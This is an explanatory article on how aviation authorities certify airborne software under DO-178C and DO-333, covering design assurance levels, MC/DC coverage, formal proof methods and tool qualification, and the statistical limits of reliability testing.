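# Certifying neural networks for aircraft: what testing and formal proof each contribute

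## How does civil aviation decide that software is fit to fly?

In aircraft certification, a public body called the certification authority examines an aircraft's design and approves it for service. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The approval covers the software on board, which the authorities assess mainly by looking at how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. DO-178C, the accepted standard for airborne software, dates from 2011. A supplement, DO-333, allows mathematical proof to replace some of the tests.

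Engineers now want to use neural networks for some aircraft functions, such as avoiding collisions and recognizing runways in camera images. A neural network is a series of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights and adds up the results. A ReLU unit then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training uses data to set the weights, and freezing the network means fixing them before it enters service, so that it computes the same function on every flight. It is still an open question what evidence could justify using such a component, and the starting point is the evidence that authorities accept for ordinary software.

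### Failure conditions and their target rates

The authority approves complete aircraft and engines, never software by itself. Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that experience has shown many hazards come from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. The authority and the applicant, usually the manufacturer, first settle which regulations apply. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that the design meets a rule.

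In the United States, the central rule for the systems of large aeroplanes is section 25.1309, and its European counterpart is largely the same. The FAA's guidance on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity and gives each category a tolerable frequency. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as the loss of all braking, regardless of which failures or errors in the systems caused it.

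| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
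| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figures are averages over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. The limit for a catastrophic condition, one in a billion flight hours, dates back to British regulators' work on Concorde. Applicants cannot satisfy the rule by calculation alone. Generally, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA does not accept a calculated rate as sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

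Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to destroy the wing's lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, so that the brakes can grip. Safety engineers would ask what happens if the panels stay down, rise late or rise when they shouldn't. Staying down lengthens the landing run, while rising on final approach can drop the aircraft short of the runway. Rushby observes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function, and here extension on final approach would probably count as catastrophic.

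### Why software receives a level

Engineers can estimate how often a valve or a circuit board will break from the recorded failure rates of similar parts. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to one condition in a system, to calculate the probability of that condition. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the code is present in every copy from the first day and causes problems whenever the inputs reach it. Under the FAA's definitions, an error, such as a mistake in requirements or design, may cause a failure but does not count as one. There is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools.

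The authorities rely on development assurance, the FAA's term for all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Testers can try every case on a simple system. On a complex or highly integrated one, they may be unable to list all the states, or there may be too many tests to run, so the applicant has to limit errors by following a disciplined development process. How rigorous that process must be depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be.

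That discipline has five grades, called design assurance levels (DALs). The *DO 178C Technical Briefing* from LDRA, another tool supplier, describes how engineers assign them under ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. Engineers analyze the hazards before they develop the system, derive a level for each function from the severity of the effects, and allocate it to the electronic hardware and software that implement the function. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition receives Level A. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor conditions, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. The software that extends the ground spoilers would be Level A.

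### The objectives of DO-178C

The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) and Rapita Systems give the same counts. Older texts often give 66, 65, 57 and 28, which are the counts for DO-178C's 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance, not a law. An applicant may propose another means, but an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the level.

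An objective specifies a result but not how to achieve it. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces the seven objectives for verifying high-level requirements. These requirements must comply with the system requirements and be traceable to them, be accurate, consistent and verifiable, be compatible with the target computer, and conform to the project's standards. The algorithms must also be accurate. The full set of objectives fills ten tables, which are listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Several of the tables cover planning, version and change control, quality assurance, and dealings with the certification authority, so much of the evidence concerns how the project was run as well as the program itself.

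The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard one level at a time. At Level D, the developer shows that the high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs from the software, and that the finished program satisfies them. Level C also covers the stages in between, which are the detailed requirements and the software architecture. The two highest levels add few objectives, but people independent of the developers must carry out more of the checks, and the tests must exercise the code more thoroughly.

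### Review, analysis and test

Developers working under the standard produce a program in four steps, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010). They first turn the system requirements into high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do. They then write low-level requirements and an architecture based on these, which define how the parts of the software will do it. Next they write source code, which they translate into executable object code and load into the target computer. Each step can introduce mistakes, so the developers have to verify the result of each one.

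DO-178C divides this verification into reviews, analyses and tests. In a review, a competent person reads a requirement or a piece of code and makes a qualitative judgement about whether it is right. An analysis is a repeatable assessment, such as calculating the longest time a routine can take. Reviews and analyses cover requirements, architecture and source code. A test runs the executable program and compares its behaviour with the requirements. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, records that the committee behind DO-178C removed the phrase "testing process" from the older text because testing is only one activity within verification.

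Every test starts from a requirement. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a certain error state, and a low-level one might be that a function computes given outputs from given inputs (Moy and Ledinot, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). The tester chooses inputs and works out the correct result from the requirement before running the program. A tester who derived the tests from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does, including its mistakes.

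Suppose the software must extend the spoilers when the pilot has armed the system and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning. (Real spoiler logic is more elaborate.) Normal range tests use combinations of inputs that occur in ordinary operation. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a wheel speed that no real wheel could reach, to check whether the program handles them. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification, which includes these tests, than on other development activities.

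### Structural coverage, with a worked example

DO-178C sets out two steps for checking whether software has been tested enough. First, the developer confirms that every requirement has test cases. Then the developer runs the tests and records which parts of the code they exercise, a measure called structural coverage. Brown and colleagues give three possible explanations for code that no test reaches: the tests for some requirement are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code is dead (it should not be in the program) or deactivated (it will not run in this configuration).

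The required structural coverage depends on the level. Level D has no structural coverage objective. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests execute every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which the tests take both branches at every branching point. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

MC/DC needs two definitions. A condition is a single expression that is true or false, such as "the wheels are spinning", and a decision is the whole formula that combines conditions. The tests must take every decision to both outcomes and every condition to both values. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which in the strictest version means while the other conditions stay fixed. The spoiler decision has three conditions:

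*armed* AND (*weight on wheels* OR *wheels spinning*)

Three conditions have eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Extend spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the system, and their outcomes differ, so arming affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight on wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for wheel spin. Tests 1 and 3 alone would achieve decision coverage. The strict version of MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, while the number of combinations doubles with each condition. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests may be enough for MC/DC.

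Suppose the requirement never mentioned wheel spin and a programmer added the condition anyway. A tester working from the requirement would have no reason to vary it. Tests 1, 2 and 3 would pass, and only the coverage record would show that no test had demonstrated the third condition's effect. The team would then have to write the missing requirement or remove the code. Rushby concludes from such cases that MC/DC makes testing thorough, exposes unreachable code, and forces developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the program's branches, because tests based on vaguer requirements would not meet the criterion.

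A program can be wrong even when its tests achieve full coverage, because coverage reveals little about combinations of values that the tests left out. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (*armed* AND *weight on wheels*) OR *wheels spinning*, the program still gives the expected answer in all four tests, and the tests still achieve MC/DC. But with the system unarmed, this version would extend the spoilers whenever the wheels spin, including during a take-off run. A different choice for test 2, unarmed with the wheels spinning and no weight on them, would also have completed the MC/DC set, and it would have caught the mistake.

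### Confidence without a failure rate

The target rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C's objectives concern whether the program is correct and how carefully it was developed, and meeting all 71 does not establish a failure rate for the software. Tables of the levels often print the target rates next to them, as Rapita Systems does, so a reader may easily take Level A to mean, wrongly, that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

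Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it is far from obvious why more evidence of correctness should make software suitable where failures must be rarer. He takes up an idea from Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, who proposed to ask how probable it is that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form, for software that has to respond to separate demands, the reasoning is

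P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect).

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1 and require enough random testing to bring the second below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1 and relies entirely on reducing the first, the probability of imperfection, through more assurance work. From incidents in service, Rushby roughly estimates that recent software has a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of a thousand, Level A may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about one in ten thousand, far from one in a billion. He offers this as a plausible guess, and the handful of incidents behind it cannot support a stronger claim.

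Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its companion document of why meeting certain sets of objectives should be enough to justify the conclusions drawn from them. They also found that the standard's reasoning relies on the software being correct and on a separate safety process to supply valid system requirements. If those requirements are wrong, a program can satisfy every objective and still do something dangerous.

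Mistakes in the requirements matter in practice. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot reported no deaths from faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Rushby likewise knew of no passenger crash that anyone had attributed to software error. Drawing on incident reports and anecdote, he traced essentially all failures of flight software to improper requirements. Both accounts predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, and investigators criticised the design and the safety assessment's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

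## When can a proof replace a test under DO-178C?

The four tests of the ground spoilers achieved MC/DC, but a program with misplaced brackets still passed them. A proof would have failed because a proof tool must account for all eight combinations of the three conditions, including the two that expose the mistake.

A tester could try all eight combinations, but trying every case becomes impractical when the inputs are numbers. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of values, which would take more than half a million years to test at a million tests a second. Formal verification is a mathematical analysis that shows a property holds for every case in a stated model, so it can cover all these pairs without running the program. DO-333 sets out when an applicant may submit this kind of evidence in place of tests.

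### Formal methods before DO-333

The 1992 standard, DO-178B, allowed engineers to use formal methods and briefly mentioned them as a possible alternative method, but engineers had trouble getting credit for the work. Joyce (2011) points out in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that this left the applicant entirely responsible for convincing the authority. Many objectives also referred explicitly to tests, so even a good proof did not fit them. Joyce reproduces a complaint from users that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a project that used formal methods. Airbus did get credit for proofs on the A380, though Joyce understood that persuading the authorities had not been trivial.

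The joint American and European committee that revised the standard first met in March 2005 and assigned formal methods to a subgroup, whose members came from manufacturers, suppliers, research bodies and the authorities. Joyce, a member of the subgroup, thinks the motives included growing discomfort with the limits of testing and the acceptance of formal methods in other industries' standards. The supplement they wrote follows the core document almost paragraph by paragraph and covers only what changes when an applicant uses formal methods. An applicant may use proof for a small part of a few objectives or as the main evidence for many.

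### What counts as a formal analysis

DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model represents some aspect of the software, such as its requirements, design or source code, in a notation with a mathematically defined grammar and meaning. Even executable object code can serve as the model, provided each instruction has the same meaning in the analysis as it does on the target computer.

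According to Brown and colleagues, who described the subgroup's draft in 2010, the applicant must justify that the notation is formal and that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property may be false. The applicant must also state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.

A sound tool must not miss a real violation, but it may fail to prove a true property or warn of an error that can never happen, and engineers then lose time on a false alarm. Many useful tools lack this guarantee, since a program that looks for mistakes is worth having even if it misses some. Joyce worried about what objective evidence of soundness an applicant could give an authority. According to a text from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, most practising engineers do not understand the concept well.

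The model must also be conservative, meaning that anything true of the model is true of the system it represents. Joyce's example is a system that controls a source of electrical power and responds to three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*. Input *x* turns the power on and *z* turns it off. If an engineer simplifies the model by leaving out *y*, the model implies that the power, once on, stays on until *z* arrives, which is true of the real system. But it also implies that the power, once off, stays off until *x* arrives, which is false because *y* can turn it on too. A conservative model would have to allow for the power coming on without *x*, so engineers could prove less with it, but anything they proved would also hold for the real system.

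### Deduction, model checking and abstract interpretation

DO-333 divides formal analyses into three families. In deductive methods, the engineer proves by logical argument that the program has the property, usually with the help of a theorem prover. The engineer gives each function a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs.

For example, a function that limits the commanded angle of a spoiler might return 50 degrees if the command *x* is greater than 50, and otherwise return *x*. Its postcondition is that the result lies between 0 and 50. If *x* > 50, the result is 50, which satisfies the postcondition. If *x* ≤ 50, the result is *x*, which could be negative, such as −10, so the proof fails. The engineer can correct the code or add the precondition *x* ≥ 0, which all code that calls the function must then satisfy. With that precondition, the two cases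 prove the postcondition for every possible command.

Model checking exhaustively searches the behaviours of a formal model for violations of a given property. The tool returns any violation it finds as a counterexample, which shows how the property fails. For the property "the spoilers never extend while the system is unarmed", the counterexample might be a sequence in which the pilot arms and then disarms the system, but the software still uses a stored copy of the old setting and extends the spoilers.

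Abstract interpretation is a kind of partial execution that tracks sets of values through a program instead of single values. Suppose a program adds two wheel speeds, each between 0 and 20,000 units, and stores the sum in a 16-bit variable that holds at most 32,767. The tool calculates that the sum lies between 0 and 40,000 and reports a possible overflow. If each speed could reach only 10,000, the sum could not exceed 20,000, and the tool would prove that this addition never overflows. Approximating the possible values can also cause false alarms. For an *x* between 0 and 10, simple interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −10 and 10, although the answer is always 0.

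Engineers choose between these methods partly by how much work each takes. According to Moy and Ledinot, model checking and abstract interpretation need no contracts, but the analysis may never finish because there are too many states, or may raise too many false alarms. Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool that looks for runtime errors such as overflows, succeeded because its makers designed it for a restricted class of software. Contracts take effort to write, but they let a prover analyze one function at a time and establish more demanding properties.

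### Which objectives a proof can meet

DO-178C already accepts analysis as evidence for requirements, architecture and source code, and the subgroup treated formal analysis as another kind of analysis. Executable code was harder to address because the older standard had provided only for testing it. The table draws on Brown and colleagues and on Moy and Ledinot.

| Objective | What formal analysis can show | What remains |
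|---|---|---|
| Compliance of each development step with the one before | The output satisfies the input, if both are formal | Review of requirements that developers added on their own account |
| Accuracy and consistency | Each statement has one meaning, and no two conflict | Review of whether the formal text matches the intent |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Conflicts with a formal description of the computer | Justification of that description |
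| Conformance to standards | Correct syntax, through automatic checks | Review of rules that no checker covers |
| Traceability | The outputs satisfy every input, and each output is necessary | Review of any items written informally |
| Executable code that meets its requirements | Compliance proved on the source code; execution time and stack use on the executable itself | Tests on the target computer |
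| No extraneous code | Nothing that earns credit | Review, or analysis other than formal |

Proof suits some requirements better than testing does, such as those stating that something must always or never happen. A formal analysis may establish this, but a finite set of tests generally cannot. Developers also add derived requirements, which do not come directly from a higher-level requirement. A prover therefore has nothing to compare them with, and only a reviewer can judge whether they are justified.

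AdaCore sells SPARK, a toolset for proving programs written in a subset of Ada, and has examined which DO-178C objectives it can meet. Moy (2017), then SPARK's product manager, claims in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that SPARK contracts can meet three of the objectives for low-level requirements: accuracy and consistency, verifiability, and conformance to standards. He claims six more for source code. He presents this as a process that AdaCore had discussed with the FAA and EASA for future applicants, so no authority had yet tried it on a real approval.

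### What replaces structural coverage

A proof doesn't run the code, so a team that drops the tests has no record of structural coverage. DO-333 replaces that record with four activities that serve the same purpose.

**Covering each requirement.** A proof shows that a requirement holds for every input, whereas a set of tests can miss cases. The proof depends on its assumptions, so the developers must verify all of them. For example, if a proof assumes that the wheel speed sensor never reports more than 10,000 units, they must show that it never does.

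A prover checks only the requirements it is given, and one may be missing without anyone noticing. The developers therefore have to show that the set of requirements is complete, with an output specified for every input condition and the input conditions specified for every output. Suppose the spoiler contract requires the spoilers to extend if the system is armed and either the gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning, and to stay down if the system is unarmed. The contract omits the case of an armed system in flight, with no weight on the gear and the wheels still. A tool can find this gap by checking whether the cases together cover all inputs. It cannot find a missing requirement about something the contract never mentions, such as a failed sensor, and Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods cannot solve that wider problem.

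To find unintended data flow, the developers list which inputs each output may depend on, and a tool compares the list with the code. The comparison would reveal, for example, that a programmer had made the spoilers depend on wheel spin when no requirement mentioned it.

**Finding extraneous code.** DO-333 explicitly excludes formal analysis for this activity. Moy and Ledinot explain that, by a result from computability theory, no tool can decide correctly for every program whether some code can ever run. A practical tool must either miss some unreachable code or flag so much reachable code that nobody can use it. Missing some would make the tool unsound, which DO-178C does not allow, so a person has to read the code. The three other activities reduce that work, because executable code that does something unintended would already have failed a proof or the data flow check.

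According to Brown and colleagues, developers who cannot show that the requirements are complete have to return to structural coverage. Joyce adds a stricter condition, that an applicant who uses any testing to show that executable code complies with its requirements also needs structural coverage from conventional tests. The subgroup had concluded that it was practical to establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. Joyce feared that a team without a good way to find unintended functions might end up doing almost as much testing as before.

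Airbus's practice is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of this. Its engineers prove that software meets its low-level requirements and test the same software against its high-level ones, and Moy and Ledinot count the proofs as satisfying all four substitutes. The disagreement may be over what counts as a component, or over the level of requirements at which the team is trying to establish coverage. It probably also helps explain why Moy, in 2017, called the lack of general consensus on how to apply DO-333 a major obstacle to its use.

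### From source code to the aircraft's computer

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler makes from it. A compiler can contain mistakes and may rearrange a program to make it faster. DO-333 therefore adds an objective called property preservation, which requires the applicant to show that whatever was proved about the source code also holds for the object code.

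The most direct approach would be to qualify the compiler by producing evidence that its translation can be trusted. Moy and Ledinot report that most projects avoid this because of the effort. Developers usually examine the compiler's output instead. They avoid language features that are hard to follow into object code, choose compiler settings that preserve the order of the program's branches, and separately verify any object code they cannot trace to a source line. Airbus analyses the object code, including the effects of the compiler options, to confirm that it preserves the property its engineers proved.

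For SPARK, Moy proposes using tests to check that the compiler preserves the program's meaning. The compiler can turn the contracts into checks that run with the program. The team runs its integration tests, which exercise the assembled software, with these checks switched on. If the compiler had changed the meaning of a function, the function's contract would very probably fail in one of the tests. The team then repeats the tests without the checks and compares the outputs, in case the checks themselves had altered the program. This gives high confidence but not proof, and it is only as good as the integration tests. Moy says that no reasonable approach can show that a compiler preserves meaning in all cases. C does, however, have CompCert, a compiler whose developers used a proof assistant to prove most of its translation correct.

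Even with a trustworthy compiler, tests on the target computer remain mandatory. Brown and colleagues expected them to stay the primary means of verifying executable code. A proof about source code does not establish how long an instruction takes, or whether a circuit behaves as its manual describes. Tools can calculate the worst-case execution time and the most stack memory a program can use directly from the executable, and the supplement's drafters thought these calculations could replace tests of the same properties. But the calculations use a model of the processor, and a test on the real computer will show some mistakes in that model. Airbus also keeps its integration tests because its engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, which no prover can use.

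### Qualifying the proof tool

Even when a proof method is sound, a bug in the program that implements it can make the result wrong, as users of neural network verifiers have found. Developers who rely on a tool's result instead of checking it themselves generally have to qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, by specifying what the tool must do and collecting evidence that it does it. DO-330's requirements are less strict for a proof tool than for a code generator, because a code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, while a proof tool can only fail to detect one.

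NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal tools had rarely gone through qualification. With the FAA's encouragement, NASA paid the avionics supplier Rockwell Collins to investigate how such tools could be qualified. The work ran from 2014 to 2016, with help from the University of Iowa, and the team prepared a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. In a parallel NASA study, researchers did the same for the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation engine CodeHawk. Both studies were exercises, and no authority was deciding whether to approve a real aircraft.

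Kind 2 is a complicated model checker and its developers keep changing it, so the Rockwell Collins team tried a way to avoid qualifying it. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes the approach. The model checker writes out a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning behind its claim, and a separate program checks it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking a finished one is usually easy, so the checker can be much simpler than the model checker. Only the checker would need qualification, since it would reject a faulty certificate whatever had gone wrong in the model checker. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) concludes that the approach is feasible. It guards against errors in the search for a proof, but it does not help if the engineer gave the tool the wrong property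 or a model that does not represent the software.

DO-330 also mentions using two dissimilar tools as one alternative to tool qualification, the idea being that two independently built tools are unlikely to make the same mistake. Pothon tried to get a forum of aviation software specialists to agree on how to justify this. The forum dropped the proposal because it was too controversial, and he published the argument as his own view.

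### Proofs in industry

Airbus began to transfer formal tools from research projects to its software teams in 2001. In 2002 its engineers used Caveat, a prover for C programs, to prove that A380 software met its low-level requirements. These proofs replaced unit tests, which check functions one at a time. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that the engineers did this for significant portions of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit. Airbus calls the technique unit proof and later used it on parts of the critical software of the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport.

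In unit proof, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract during detailed design and specifies the permitted data flow. A programmer then writes the function in C. A tool extracts the actual data flow from the code, and an engineer compares it with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and the engineer analyses whatever it could not prove. If the function changes later, the team can rerun the proof automatically. Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because this reduces maintenance work, but they publish no figure for Airbus.

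Airbus also uses tools to bound stack use and execution time, detect runtime errors and assess the accuracy of floating-point arithmetic, but it does not regard these analyses as substitutes for tests. Its example of a method that replaced tests is unit proof, which replaced both normal range and robustness tests of individual functions, except tests for runtime errors.

Since 2004, Dassault Aviation's engineers have experimented with proving the robustness of flight control software for its Falcon business jets. A tool generates the software as C code from graphical models, and the engineers analyse it in units that average about 50,000 lines. Each model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold however abnormal the inputs are, and 90 percent of these are simple range limits. Abstract interpretation proves about 85 percent of the assertions, and the engineers use deductive provers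 for the rest.

An expert needs about a person-month to set up the automated analysis, after which the engineers can rerun it largely on their own. The older manual check also takes about a person-month, but the engineers have to repeat it for every release. The analysis therefore saves nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. Ten releases would save about nine person-months if no large change to the algorithms forces the expert to start again.

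This saving came from replacing a manual argument with a proof, although Moy and Ledinot present the case as one of proof replacing tests. Dassault had found that tests designed to break the internal assertions would be costly and inconclusive, so its engineers had argued by hand that abnormal inputs could not break them. The proof probably made the evidence stronger as well as cheaper, but the case does not show how many tests a proof saves. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors also came largely from the two manufacturers and from companies that work on such tools, and they chose projects that had gone well.

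NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, a 2014 report by Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins, shows how all three families could supply evidence for one product. The example is a dual-channel flight guidance system, which calculates the commands that steer an aircraft along its intended path. Separate studies use theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, and each traces its results to DO-178C's verification objectives. The report is meant as guidance for applicants and authorities and does not represent a complete certification effort. It makes a good case that the objectives are workable, but no authority had to accept the evidence.

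In February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. Airbus had obtained its approval for unit proof as an alternative under the earlier DO-178B. Lockheed Martin had used SPARK for the control software of the C-130J military transport in 1997, and BAE Systems later proved critical properties of that software during maintenance. Proof had therefore been used on flying aircraft before 2017, but mostly by companies that had negotiated their own terms for using it.

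### A requirement precise enough to prove

To prove that a program meets a requirement, the requirement must be stated in a formal notation. If it is written in ordinary language, someone has to translate it, and a reviewer must confirm that the translation is a conservative representation of the original. Joyce found it unclear how to show this acceptably. Brown and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to show if the gap in meaning between the two versions is too large.

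The translation is useful in itself because it makes engineers answer questions they would otherwise leave until they wrote the code. To turn "extend the spoilers on landing" into a contract, they have to define landing in terms of signals that the computer receives. The formula from the worked example defines it as weight on the gear or spinning wheels, and a prover can confirm that the code matches the formula for every input.

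A proof cannot confirm that the definition of being on the ground is right. On a wet runway, an aircraft may touch down so lightly that the gear barely compresses, while its tyres slide on a film of water and do not spin. The formula then keeps the spoilers down when the pilot needs them, and a correct proof would guarantee that they stay down. A similar problem delayed the spoilers of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can show that code complies with its requirements, but not that those requirements capture what the system needs to be safe.

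An engineer who has no contract for a function can still prove a few properties, such as that it never overflows a variable or reads outside an array, since those are errors in any program. To prove that the function gives the right output, the engineer must be able to define the right output for every input it may receive.

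## How much can testing alone establish?

To test a program, an engineer needs to know whether the outputs it produces are right, which is often easier than defining the right output for every possible input. A program that runs for a long time without a wrong output probably fails rarely. The longest time between failures that such a record can support is easy to calculate, and for the most critical aircraft functions it is far below the target.

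### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and that the outcome of one hour has no effect on the next. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester wants to claim that the rate is below a target *p*. If the true rate were *p* or higher, the probability of seeing no failure in *t* hours would be at most e^(−pt). The tester runs the test long enough to make this no larger than a small number *a*:

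e^(−pt) ≤ a, and therefore t ≥ ln(1/a) / p.

If no failure occurs in that time, the tester can claim a failure rate below *p* with confidence 1 − *a*. This means that software that misses the target would pass the test at most a fraction *a* of the time. The probability that this particular program meets the target also depends on what the tester knew before the test, so it need not equal 1 − *a*.

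For 99% confidence, *a* is 0.01 and ln(1/*a*) is about 4.6.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

Ten units running in parallel without failure for about six months could support a claim, at 99% confidence, of one failure in ten thousand hours. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take 10,000 units more than 50 years. Accepting 95% confidence would cut the time by only about a third. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for the billion-hour claim from 4.6 billion to about 6.6 billion hours of testing. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new program and must generally start the test again.

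The same rule works for software that responds to separate demands, with demands counted instead of hours. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the software that shuts down the reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, because a separate hard-wired system provided further protection. Showing with 99% confidence that the software meets this target takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence.

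### Attempts to shorten the wait

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method then available could avoid these test times. Their main example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

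Some engineers had hoped to use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as developers remove faults and then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing the first six faults brought the probability of failure per input below 0.0008. According to the fitted curve, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

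The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

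Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could measure each version's failure rate and calculate the rate of joint failures from it. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, so a vote among three should have been roughly 480 times better than a single version if failures were independent. Hatton later analyzed the same data and found that the vote was only five to nine times better.

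Testers also cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### What a clean record implies about the future

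Littlewood and Strigini asked a more direct question: if software has run for *t₀* hours without failing, how likely is it to survive another *t* hours? They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as evidence arrives. To represent an observer who knows nothing else, they chose a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t₀* failure-free hours, the revised probability density for the rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this density:

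P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer should expect an even chance of another 1,000. The chance that the software fails in the next hour is 1 in 1,001. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would take about a billion clean hours, the same order of magnitude as the zero-failure rule gives.

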